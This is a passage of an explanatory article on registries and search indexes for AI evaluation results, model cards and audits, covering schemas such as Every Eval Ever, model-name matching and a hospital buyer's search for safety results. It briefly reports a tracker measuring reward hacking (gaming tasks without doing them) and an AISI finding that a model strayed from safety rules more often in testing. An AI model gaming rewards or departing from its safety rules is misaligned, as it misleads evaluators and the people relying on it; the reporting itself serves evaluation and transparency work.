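# Registries and Search Indexes for AI Evaluations, Model Cards and Audit Results

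## Where AI test results and model documentation are published

Registries and search indexes for AI evaluations list the tests, descriptions and inspections that exist for an AI model and where to read them. A *registry* is a central directory to which developers, evaluators or curators submit entries. A *crawled index* is a searchable list that software builds by collecting files from the places where others publish them. Both exist because developers, universities, testing firms and government agencies each publish on their own sites and in their own formats, and nobody is responsible for keeping it all together.

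An *evaluation* is a test of an AI model or system with a stated method and a result. Researchers usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some evaluations measure what a system can do in areas such as hacking or biology, and others test for bad behaviour such as lying. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For example, OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers to health questions against rubrics written by doctors. An *audit* is an examination of an AI system against stated criteria by someone other than the team that built it. Audits may become more common. NPR reports that in September 2026 executives of six large AI companies signed a document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

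A *model card* is a document describing a model's intended use, training, test results and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) summarises their version as covering a model's characteristics, intended uses and performance across demographic groups, with an emphasis on fairness. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of many model cards, which found that the evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete. Developers of the largest models now publish a much longer document with each major release, which most of them call a *system card*.

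Results are also either *first-party*, meaning the model's developer reports them, or *third-party*, meaning anyone else does. A result can be first-party even when outsiders ran the test, because developers often hire outside testers and publish the findings in their own system cards.

### How scattered the material is

Evaluation results appear in incompatible formats across leaderboards, model cards, benchmark papers and company blogs, according to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) adds whitepapers, system cards and GitHub README files. Results also appear in evaluators' own reports and regulators' files.

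Mamirov and colleagues read the documentation of five leading models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models for download, and counted 947 different section names. When they grouped the names by meaning, they found 97 names for sections about how to use a model, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for the licence. Software that looks for a section called "Evaluation" will therefore miss much of what developers wrote about evaluation.

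The contents were also uneven. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered model architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often only superficially. The percentages are rough because 100 cards is a small sample of a very large site, but chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the variety of headings.

The paper attributes the disorder more to weak incentives than to carelessness. Thorough documentation takes staff time and can expose commercial secrets, and the people who know the facts work in separate engineering, safety and communications teams. Developers also face several competing templates, none of them authoritative.

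### One buyer's search

Suppose a hospital is considering ChatGPT for Healthcare, the institutional version of OpenAI's assistant. Jain's *OpenAI Rolls Out ChatGPT for Hospitals* lists Cedars-Sinai, Boston Children's Hospital and several other large American health systems among the product's first customers. The hospital's buyer assumes that the product will run on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest top model, and tries to collect every safety evaluation of that model.

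The first place to look is the developer's website. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives scores for professional work, science and everyday tasks, while the safety results are in the system card, on a separate site. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through that card and found results from four outside groups. Sequitur Research and SecureBio covered biological risk, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the firm Irregular covered hacking. OpenAI's own high-level biology tests showed a slight decline from the previous model, while Sequitur found large improvements. A buyer sees these results only as OpenAI chose to publish them, and cannot tell from the card whether the outside groups found anything more.

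OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, so results for one model can appear under another's name. Documents also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and corrected its HealthBench scores on September 22 after finding a misconfiguration in the tests, so copies saved before the correction contain the wrong scores. The August update to the GPT-5.6 card is available as a web page and as a PDF at a different address. It covers models that share a name with versions still in use elsewhere, and OpenAI distinguishes the two sets only by month, July or August.

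The buyer will probably find no official card on Hugging Face, because OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra as a service and does not offer it for download. Reuel and colleagues had the same problem when they assembled data on models, so they used one catalogue for models on Hugging Face and another for proprietary ones. GitHub is better for test materials than for results. OpenAI has made its clinical benchmark, HealthBench Professional, openly available (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*), and a hospital with enough technical staff could run it. The buyer will seldom learn from a code repository who else has run a benchmark.

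Leaderboards are more independent. In early December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. That is a current third-party result for the right model. But the benchmarks test how models behave as autonomous agents, and a low rate of reward hacking is weak evidence of how well a model gives advice on chest pain. Gray Swan also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI's system card. The firm says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but the buyer has to take that on trust.

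The most relevant study may be in a journal, under a name the buyer did not search for. In February 2026 dpa-AFX's *Independent Review Raises Safety Concerns Over ChatGPT Health Feature* reported on a test published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each under 16 different conditions, for a total of 960 responses. In more than half of the cases that needed immediate hospital care, the system advised staying at home or booking a routine appointment. The study's title names a consumer product but no model version, and the product has had newer models since. OpenAI replied in part that its models keep changing. It is unclear whether the finding applies to GPT-6.2 Astra in a hospital product, and a model can perform very differently inside a product. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional by itself and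 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians.

Evaluators publish on their own schedule. On September 28, AISI released a study of GPT-6 Astra, 25 days after the model's system card came out. According to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese report that draws on AFP, AISI found that the model strayed from safety rules more often in testing than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI's system card had described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and AISI may have measured different things, but a buyer who read only the card would not know there was a disagreement to look into. One who found the AISI study would still need to work out how much of it applies to version 6.2.

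The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled medical devices, according to ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that has just won an FDA contract to track how such devices perform in hospitals and publish its findings. The FDA organises its records by device, which helps a hospital buying an image-reading tool but makes them a poor place to look up a general-purpose model. Federal certification rules for health-record software have also required model-card information about the decision-support tools inside it, but Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that a new rule removes this requirement from December 28, 2026. The American Hospital Association had asked the government to keep it, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

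By this point the buyer has perhaps half a dozen documents, covering three or four versions of the model and at least two products. The documents don't show whether the set is complete.

### Existing, public, findable, interpretable

People often complain that information about AI models is "not available". This can mean that a document does not exist because nobody ran the test, that it exists but is not public, that it is public but hard to find, or that a reader can find it but cannot interpret it.

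OpenAI said a panel of doctors reviewed 3,500 responses and preferred its free model's to those of physicians, but it had not published the results for outside review when Search Engine Journal covered the announcement in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*. Hospitals also hold unpublished results. Mount Sinai, in New York, has an assurance lab that tests higher-risk AI tools for performance and bias before staff use them. The lab reports to the health system's own governance team, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, and another hospital considering the same tool has no obvious way to learn the results. The *Nature Medicine* study and the AISI report are public, so buyers only have to find them.

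Published scores can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra two scores on HealthBench Professional, 68.2 and 64.7. The lower one includes a penalty for long answers of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A reader who sees the two figures on different websites could easily mistake them for results from two tests, or for a decline in performance. OpenAI also warns that scores in its older system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Many published results omit the settings needed to repeat them. Even a fully documented result may not apply more widely. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to be sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

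A registry mainly makes published results easier to find. It cannot supply results for tests that were never run or give access to confidential files, though it might record that a confidential file exists, and fixed fields make entries somewhat easier to read. An empty search is evidence that nothing was published only if the registry contains nearly everything. Otherwise, the results may exist but be hard to find. For example, the automated scoring system that Mamirov and colleagues built marks a topic "Absent" when it finds no relevant information, so a developer that never tested for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) can receive the same mark as one whose jailbreak results are in a badly labelled PDF.

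### Who searches, and for what

A hospital buying an AI product needs results for the current version and the use it has in mind. Legal 500's *Part 2* (2026), a guide to principles from Ontario's privacy and human rights commissioners, suggests that health-care buyers try to obtain information including known limitations, error rates, testing methods and monitoring requirements. Documents collected separately from each vendor are hard to compare. TechTarget reports that Inova Health, in Virginia, had difficulty comparing vendors' performance reports because each covered a single feature. Inova used to collect vendors' answers in Word files and track its tools in spreadsheets. It now has about 70 AI features in use and adds a dozen or more a month.

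A regulator wants to see everything a developer has reported about a model, with dates and versions, so that it can notice missing tests and claims that changed without notice. A researcher often starts from a benchmark and wants every model's score on it, along with the test settings, in a form that software can read. These needs conflict slightly, because a buyer would prefer not to see superseded results, while the regulator and the researcher need someone to keep them.

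Directories can be filled by submission or by crawling. In a submission directory, somebody fills in a form for each entry. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a partnership of health systems and companies, runs one for medical tools, in which vendors complete a standard form called the *Applied Model Card*. The entries follow one structure and each has a responsible party, but the directory contains only what people submit. Crawling doesn't need anyone's cooperation. *AI Transparency Atlas* describes a pipeline that is similar to crawling but simpler. For each of 50 models, the software generated search queries on 23 topics, gathered the public text they returned, and had three language models vote on how complete it was. The whole process cost under $3. Software like this can cover a developer that would never fill in a form, but it misses anything its searches don't find and can mistake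 one version of a model for another. Some projects combine the two approaches. Every Eval Ever, for example, is a shared repository that takes contributions and converts the output of existing testing software into a common format.

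## What an entry records and how it identifies a model

Every Eval Ever uses a common *schema*, a fixed list of the fields that an entry must or may contain and the format of each. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, launched it in February 2026. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) described version 0.2.2 in *Every Eval Ever* in June, after collecting structured comments from about 40 researchers and less structured comments from about 110. Each record is a JSON file that covers one run of one model. JSON is a plain-text format of named values that people can read and programs can sort.

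### The fields of a record

Most results come from a *harness*, the program that gives a model a benchmark's questions and scores its answers. Reuel and colleagues reproduce a record from HELM, Stanford University's harness, for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows part of the record, for one of the five benchmarks in the run.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| evaluation_id | helm_capabilities / openai_gpt-4o-2024-11-20 / 1777589796 | Test suite, model, and time of filing |
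| source_type | documentation | Somebody copied the score from a published page |
| source_organization_name | crfm | The Stanford centre that runs HELM |
| evaluator_relationship | third_party | OpenAI did not run the test |
| eval_library | helm, version unknown | The harness |
| model id | openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Developer and model name |
| inference_platform | unknown | The service through which the tester reached the model |
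| evaluation_name | MMLU-Pro | The benchmark, a set of hard multiple-choice questions |
| evaluation_description | COT correct | Share of right answers when the model reasons in writing first |
| lower_is_better | false | A higher score is better |
| score | 0.713 | On a scale from 0 to 1 |

Entries record who ran the test because developers have reasons to report their own models favourably. The relationship field can hold "first_party", "third_party" or "self", the last for contributors who file their own tests. This field is one of the less settled parts of the schema. EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, which collects contributors' comments up to July 2026, lists 79 open comments and none resolved. One contributor asked why the field relates the tester only to the model's developer and ignores whoever wrote the benchmark, since OpenAI could be tester, developer and benchmark author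 at once. For example, a record of OpenAI's own HealthBench score for GPT-6 Astra would be labelled "first_party", but a reader could not learn from that label that OpenAI also wrote the benchmark.

The model block records the model's name, its developer and how the tester accessed it. A tester who used a company's online service names the service, and one who ran the model on their own machines names the software and its version. These details matter because the same model can give different answers through different providers.

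The entry can then list generation settings, including the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word), the maximum answer length and the number of attempts. For tests of agents, submitters can add the tools available to the model and the limits on its run. They leave out any setting they don't know rather than fill in a likely default. All these settings are optional, and the GPT-4o record has none for its MMLU-Pro score.

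A score also needs a rule for reading it. Batzner and colleagues give the example of 0.31, which is a good result on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, and a poor one on a coding test. A subtler case is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. To compute it, a program adds up the model's prediction errors over the whole text (call the sum L), divides by a count N, and raises the constant *e* to the result:

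perplexity = e^(L/N)

Some programs set N to the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and others set it to the number of words. For Meta's Llama-2-7B, with the same text and the same L, the perplexity is 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. Anyone who saw only the label "perplexity" might conclude that one copy of the model was much worse than the other.

Finally, a submitter can attach a companion file with one line for every question, giving the prompt, the correct answer, the model's reply and its mark, or for an agent the full transcript with every tool use. Batzner and colleagues used such files to check some of HELM's published results. They re-ran three older models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the marks question by question. On one benchmark, the official replies from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real but mostly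 wrong answers. On another, the two runs had drawn different questions from the same dataset, although both used the same HELM recipe. From the totals alone, a researcher could have seen that the results disagreed, but would have had little sign of why.

### Two scores for LLaMA 65B

MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, tests knowledge across 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU under the HELM harness and 48.8 under another popular harness, lm-eval-harness. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, researchers at Hugging Face noticed the conflict and traced it to the harnesses after a lengthy investigation.

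Harnesses can differ in how they word the prompt and in what they accept as an answer. In the log files that Batzner and colleagues describe, lm-eval-harness scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, while HELM compares the text that the model produced with the right answer. A model that gives the right option the highest probability but phrases its answer oddly could pass the first check and fail the second. A buyer who compared LLaMA's 48.8 with a rival's HELM score would be comparing the harnesses as much as the models.

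Every Eval Ever accepts both scores as valid records, with different entries in the harness field, and does not rule on which is correct. If somebody submits a third score for LLaMA 65B without naming the harness, the checking software issues a warning but accepts it, and researchers who need to know the harness can filter it out. This is an improvement on two scores with no harness named, but a reader still has to find out what each harness does. The harness version also matters, and in the GPT-4o record it is "unknown".

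### Which model was it?

Reuel and colleagues found the same model under the names "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. These names may not always refer to the same model. "gpt-4-0613" is a snapshot, a version fixed in June 2023. "gpt-4" is an alias that OpenAI has pointed at more than one snapshot, so a result under that name may belong to gpt-4-0613 or another version, depending on the test date. "OpenAI GPT-4" looks like a label that somebody typed into a leaderboard, and it could mean either.

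Every Eval Ever asks submitters to identify a model as "developer/model", using its name on Hugging Face or, if it isn't there, its exact name in the company's API. These identifiers are only as precise as the developer's own names. OpenAI's names often include a date, but Google's "gemini-2.5-pro" does not. The repository also holds scores from an April 2025 test of "mistral-large-latest", a name meant to refer to whichever version is newest.

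Inconsistent spelling can also split one model's results. When Batzner and colleagues counted the most-tested models in the repository, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appeared separately, with 610 and 604 runs. A search for one exact spelling would have found about half of the results.

For models that people can download, a *hash* is a better identifier than a name. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from the contents of a file. If one character of the file changes, the hash comes out completely different, so two people whose files have the same hash can be confident that they have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). However, converting the weights to another file format changes the hash even if the model behaves the same, and the hash doesn't cover the software that runs the model, which can also affect the answers.

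Every Eval Ever uses hashes for the companion file and for individual questions, but its model block, as Batzner and colleagues describe it, has no dedicated field for a hash of the weights. One contributor to the July review wanted to require a field for how the tester deployed the model, and a link to the weights wherever they are public. That would help, but the file behind a link can change, and a hash would reveal the change.

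Outsiders cannot compute a hash for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer can replace the weights, rewrite the hidden instructions or adjust the filters without changing the model's name. It could publish a hash itself, but outsiders could not check that the model answering them matched it. A dated name is useful, but readers have to trust the developer not to change the model behind it. Where the name has no date, as with the GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI tells apart only by month, the date of the test is the best clue to the version.

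Yet the schema makes the date of the test optional and requires only the date on which the record was created. The record for the GPT-4o score in the table was created on April 30, 2026, about 17 months after the date in the snapshot's name. Contributors to the review noted that copied results often come without a test date, which is presumably why the schema does not require one. As a result, the entries with the vaguest model names are also likely to lack the date that could have clarified them.

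### Matching names after the fact

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues published in June 2026, is a website and a set of programs that combine Every Eval Ever's records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. This requires matching the different names used for the same benchmark or model.

The software puts each name in lower case and replaces punctuation and spaces with a single separator, so that "MMLU-Pro", "mmlu pro" and "mmlu/pro" become the same string. It stores version endings separately. Then it looks for the name in a table of known aliases, which the team filled partly from its two catalogues of models. It tries the original spelling, then the cleaned-up one, and then a version without certain endings, such as tags for compressed copies of a model. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for a person to review.

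In the GPT-4o record, the name "openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20" becomes the stable identifier "openai/gpt-4o", with "2024-11-20" recorded as the variant and the original string preserved. Someone looking for every GPT-4o score will find this one and can still see which snapshot it came from. Keeping the original string is the most important part of the design because it allows a later reader to undo a wrong match.

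To test the matching, the team sampled 200 names of each kind from the repository and checked the results by hand. The software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. The team had refined its rules on the same collection, so accuracy on unfamiliar names is probably lower. Wrong matches can put unrelated tests side by side, and missed matches can hide that two groups ran the same test.

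The figure for models is impressive, but it measures only whether a label was matched to the right name. It can't be used to determine which snapshot a tester used under the label "gpt-4". Merging compressed copies with their originals can also mislead a buyer who is considering the compressed copy, since compression can make a model worse.

In one of the paper's own examples, the name "Llama 3.2" may be too broad. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, which Reuel and colleagues present as two organisations disagreeing about one model. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters. The 41-point gap is larger than the one the harnesses produced for LLaMA 65B, and the two organisations may have tested different models.

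### Five levels for locating a score

Benchmarks have an identity problem of their own. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" sounds complete, but MATH is a large collection of competition problems, and testers use different parts of it. Evaluation Cards therefore gives every score a path through five levels:

- *Family*: a group of related benchmarks.
- *Composite*: a named package in which somebody publishes several benchmarks together. Not every benchmark belongs to one.
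- *Benchmark*: a single test with its own dataset and scoring method.
- *Split*: a part of the benchmark, such as the algebra questions.
- *Metric*: the scoring rule.

The GPT-5 score resolves to the MATH family, the package of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the benchmark MATH-500, the split "advanced-math", and the metric accuracy. It therefore comes from Artificial Analysis's run of MATH-500, a smaller set drawn from MATH. A rival's score on the full MATH benchmark would have a different path, and the software would not treat the two as the same measurement.

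The levels also separate summary scores from the scores they combine. HELM's record for GPT-4o contains five benchmark scores and a "Mean score" of 0.634. Evaluation Cards breaks the record into six results, marks the mean as a summary and leaves it out of general rankings. It has to use its own rules to identify the mean, because Every Eval Ever has no flag for summary scores. A contributor to the July review complained of also having to guess which scores were summaries.

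Three organisations report scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The highest comes from Artificial Analysis, which is also the source of the 0.994, and Reuel and colleagues do not explain why these two figures differ. The two scores may come from different settings of GPT-5, which can spend more or less effort on reasoning. The five levels of a path describe the test but not the model's settings, so a reader still needs the other fields of the record.

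### What an audit entry needs

An audit rarely boils down to one score, and most of the fields above fit it badly. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, worked out what a reader needs in order to interpret an audit, drawing on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. They arrived at six features:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and track record
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose
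- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- the integrity of the process, meaning who selected the auditors and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Auditors should also give their reasons, assumptions and limitations throughout. They can put all of this in a section of a system card instead of a separate document.

Access changes the meaning of a finding more than any other feature. Suppose a registry holds two entries for the same model, and both read "external audit, no serious biological risk found". One team spent three days testing the public product with its safeguards on, and the other spent six weeks testing a version that did not refuse requests. Only the second audit provides much evidence about what the model could do for somebody who got past the safeguards, but the two entries look the same if the registry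 has no field for access.

The scope of an audit also matters, because a bare model can perform differently from a finished product with its own instructions, filters and search tools. GPT-5.4, for example, scored eleven points higher inside ChatGPT for Clinicians than on its own. Staufer and colleagues also want auditors to state what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training.

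An auditor who hopes for another contract from the developer has a reason to be lenient. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and developers have to pay for audits if nobody else will. But Every Eval Ever's relationship field would be "third_party" both for a firm paid by the developer and for a university group with its own grant. Reuel and colleagues list a further value, "collaborative", which describes many audits more accurately but still doesn't show who paid.

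These are also the facts that reports most often omit. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each feature, with 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. Scope averaged 1.25 and method 1.15, while access averaged 0.35 and integrity 0.15. Only seven reports gave any details of access, and none gave a full account. Only three gave any information about selection or payment, and all three were developers' own papers. The reports by outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and AISI) all scored zero for integrity. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report can get full marks for independent review by stating that it had none and explaining why. The sample is small and reporting may have improved since, but a registry that filled these fields from published reports would have left most of them empty.

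### How many fields to require

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lighter format, separate from Evaluation Cards despite the similar name. An EvalCard is a short set of tables for a whole model, whereas Every Eval Ever has one file per run. The developer lists the types of input and the languages tested, then the scores with their benchmark, metric and prompting method, then safety results and any outside risk assessments. The card should be easy to write, read and find, for instance as a file named evalcard.md in the main folder of the model's GitHub repository.

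This short format is much easier for a person to read than a JSON file. But it has no column for the harness or the temperature, so LLaMA's two MMLU scores would seem to contradict each other unless the developer added a footnote. Despite its length, the format is hard to complete from published documents. When Dhar and colleagues made a card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, they had no metric to enter for six of the eleven capability scores, and nothing to enter under safety or outside assessments.

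Hugging Face's format for showing a score on a model page requires even less, only the benchmark, the task and the number, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. A link to a fuller record is optional.

Every Eval Ever is somewhere in between. Its designers included a field only if an existing framework or publication reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others could be expected to supply it in future. Seven of a record's nine top-level fields are mandatory, but submitters can meet some of the requirements by entering "unknown", and the generation settings are optional. Several contributors to the July review wanted firmer rules.

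The argument against mandatory fields is that people will stop submitting. Reuel and colleagues point out that earlier forms and checklists were never widely adopted, partly because evaluators had to write the same things again. Strict rules would also exclude most existing scores. On the current Evaluation Cards site (EvalEval Coalition, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*), 78% of the scores lack at least one item of the test setup. Someone copying a ten-year-old leaderboard into a registry usually can't supply the temperature setting, so a mandatory field would make them guess, write "unknown" or give up.

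This argument is strong for copied results but weak for new ones. Someone who has just run a test has the settings in the log, and Every Eval Ever provides converters that read them automatically from HELM, lm-eval-harness and AISI's Inspect AI. Requiring the settings, the exact model name and the date of the test would add almost no work for these submitters. The schema's source field already separates copied scores from fresh runs, so the schema could apply different rules to each.

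Some gaps in an entry are deliberate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), tells evaluators to specify the configuration they tested but to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. A registry therefore needs to mark withheld fields differently from unknown ones. In Every Eval Ever, about 81% of records have no entry for the platform that served the model, and another 18% list it as "unknown". In both cases, readers can't tell whether the tester withheld the platform or didn't know it.

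The case for mandatory fields is stronger for audits, because there are far fewer audits and the people who file them know the details. They can describe access, scope and payment in a few sentences. Auditors bound by confidentiality could enter "withheld", which would at least show a buyer what to ask the developer about.

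## Directories filled by submission

Someone has to prepare each entry in a submission directory, send it in and deal with complaints about it. Every Eval Ever illustrates this process well because the project publishes its rules and accepts results from anyone. One record in EvalEval's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* shows that xAI's model grok-2-1212 scored 3.8% on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants. The nonprofit Arcadia Impact ran the test in AISI's harness, Inspect AI.

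### From test log to published record

Few people would type such a record by hand, so converters write it from the harness's log. HELM spreads each run over four or five files, which its converter has to combine. The Inspect converter can sometimes make a model's name more precise. If the log gives the name as "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" but the model's replies carry a dated name, the record will use "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". Volunteers have added converters for about 15 other sources, mostly public leaderboards.

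The submitter then names each file with a long random identifier, puts it in a folder for the benchmark, developer and model, and uploads it to Hugging Face as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a maintainer must approve. Submitters can do this by dragging the files into a browser window. A bot checks that the required fields are present, each value is of the right type and any companion file exists. Submitters can run most of these checks on their own computers first. A core maintainer reviews the submission and publishes it.

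The automatic checks cover only the form of a record. A score of 0.59 miscopied as 0.95 would pass, since both are valid numbers between 0 and 1. Maintainers might notice the error, but the contributor guide that Batzner and colleagues reproduce does not require them to compare numbers with their sources.

According to EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*, the Evaluation Cards website puts a check mark on results that an organisation sent from a Hugging Face account tied to its own page there. The mark protects readers from impostors and careless copyists, but it doesn't show that the test was fair, and some readers will probably think it does. A developer's flattering score could carry the mark while a university's critical result lacked it because a volunteer had copied the result from a paper. A label such as "sent by the developer" would be harder to misread.

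### AISI and reproducible results

On September 22, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) announced joint work by the two organisations. Their tools already work together. AISI wrote Inspect AI and, with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, created *Inspect Evals*, a public library of ready-made tests for it. A tester can take a benchmark from the library, run it and convert the log into an Every Eval Ever record.

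For submitters who work this way, the converter copies the prompt template, software versions and generation settings where the log includes them. Another tester can then start from the same code and settings.

Results can differ even when the code is the same. Batzner and colleagues re-ran HELM benchmarks and found that one test had drawn different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows in the dataset. Submitters therefore need to record the version of the test as well as its name. The inspect-evals library changes often enough for this to matter. UK AISI published version 0.30.0 on November 23, and in that release it also invites outsiders to add their own tests to a registry (*inspect-evals 0.30.0*, 2026).

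### Corrections and disputes

Nobody edits a record after the maintainers have accepted it, because a researcher may already have used it in an analysis and could not repeat that analysis if the numbers had changed. If a submitter misspells a model's name, the correction goes in a second record, and each record has a field that points to the other. If the source data turn out to be faulty, the record stays in place with a "retracted" flag and a short reason.

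Disagreements over method are harder to settle. Batzner and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a contributor copies scores from a public leaderboard for AI agents. The developers of one agent object that the leaderboard used an outdated harness. Another contributor wants to keep the scores because the leaderboard published them. Under the project's rules, the maintainers would keep the record, flag it as "disputed" with a link to the discussion, and invite the developers to submit a new run. As with LLaMA's two MMLU scores, they would not decide who was right. No real dispute had arisen when the paper came out in June 2026, so the rules were still a proposal.

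Keeping both results is sensible when two careful testers used different methods. It works less well for plain mistakes, because the flag goes into an optional field for miscellaneous details. A program that averages all of a model's scores will include the disputed ones unless it checks for the flag.

Corrections also have to reach the places that reuse the data. Evaluation Cards publishes dated snapshots of its collection and corrects errors only in a later snapshot, according to EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*. Submitters can also send a result to the model's page on Hugging Face, so a wrong number could appear in three places, and a correction in one may not reach the other two at the same time. Anyone who spots an error can report it, with a source, through a feedback form, and EvalEval's *How to use Evaluation Cards* also lists an issue tracker and a discussion page.

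### What the repository holds

On May 4, 2026, Every Eval Ever held more than 200,000 results from over a hundred contributions. Batzner and colleagues count 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. They also estimate what it would cost to produce the results again. They assume 1,000 questions per test, with 100 tokens in each question and 20 in each answer, and add 60% for a second model that grades the answers. At a mid-range price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, one run costs:

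(160,000 × $3 + 32,000 × $15) / 1,000,000 = $0.96

For 230,000 runs, that comes to about $221,000. The total would be about $4,000 with the cheapest models and no grader, and about $368,000 with expensive models. The true figure is probably higher, because tests of agents cost far more than this. However, few people would pay to repeat tests of models that nobody uses any more.

Testers did not submit most of these results themselves. About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Another 12%, or 27,444 runs, come from Hugging Face, and all of these seem to be copied from its Open LLM Leaderboard. That leaderboard has six benchmarks, several of which have 4,574 runs each, and 27,444 is exactly six times 4,574. The other 25 sources on the list account for the remaining 17% or so.

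A few people with good scripts therefore filled most of the repository. This was efficient, and it brought in thousands of obscure models that their developers would never have submitted, but it makes the repository's size weak evidence that testers are willing to submit. The source organisations include Google DeepMind, with 108 runs, and Amazon's research arm, with 16, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Scores for the big developers' models are in the repository mainly because other people copied or measured them.

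Who filed a record also affects how readers should interpret its gaps. EvalEval's guide for developers describes an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". That is a reasonable reading if the developer filed the record. But if a script copied the score from a table in somebody else's paper, the developer may have published the missing detail elsewhere.

The headline counts are rough too. The list of the 25 most-tested models includes "Human", with 545 runs, and has Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice each, under different spellings. The benchmarks include both "MMLU-PRO" and "MMLU-Pro leaderboard", and the most-used entry is "Artificial Analysis LLM API", a data feed that covers many benchmarks. The list of sources has the Allen Institute for AI twice, once under its full name and once as "Ai2". The number of distinct models is therefore lower than 22,235, though it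 is hard to tell by how much. The benchmark count could be too high or too low.

### Errors and duplicates

Converters save submitters from typing errors but introduce other errors, each of which affects everyone who uses the converter. When lm-eval-harness gives no numeric score for a question, its converter enters a score of 0 and marks the answer as wrong, so a researcher studying individual answers cannot tell a wrong answer from a missing score. If a HELM log has no date for the model's replies, the HELM converter enters the date of the conversion as the date of the test. An old run could then look recent, which is worse than leaving the date blank, since a blank wouldn't mislead readers.

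These defaults violate the project's principle of leaving out unknown settings, and they should be easy to fix. But because nobody edits accepted records, a fix will help only new records unless somebody files replacements for the old ones.

Duplicates are partly a result of policy, because every run gets its own identifier, even if it has the same model, benchmark and settings as another. Two testers can get different results from identical settings, and merging their runs would hide the difference. The bot warns about records that share a model, benchmark, metric and evaluator, but doesn't reject them. Researchers have to remove duplicates themselves, and Batzner and colleagues plan to supply tools for this.

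Copied scores make the job harder, because research papers often compare a new model with older ones by reprinting scores from earlier publications. Suppose ten papers reprint OpenAI's score for GPT-4o on some benchmark, and a script collects all ten. The repository would then hold ten records from ten sources, all of a single test by OpenAI, and a reader could mistake them for ten tests that agree. The bot would probably miss this, because the records could differ in the evaluator or in the spelling of the model's name. A field for where a score was first published would help, although submitters would often have to enter "unknown".

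### Other operators

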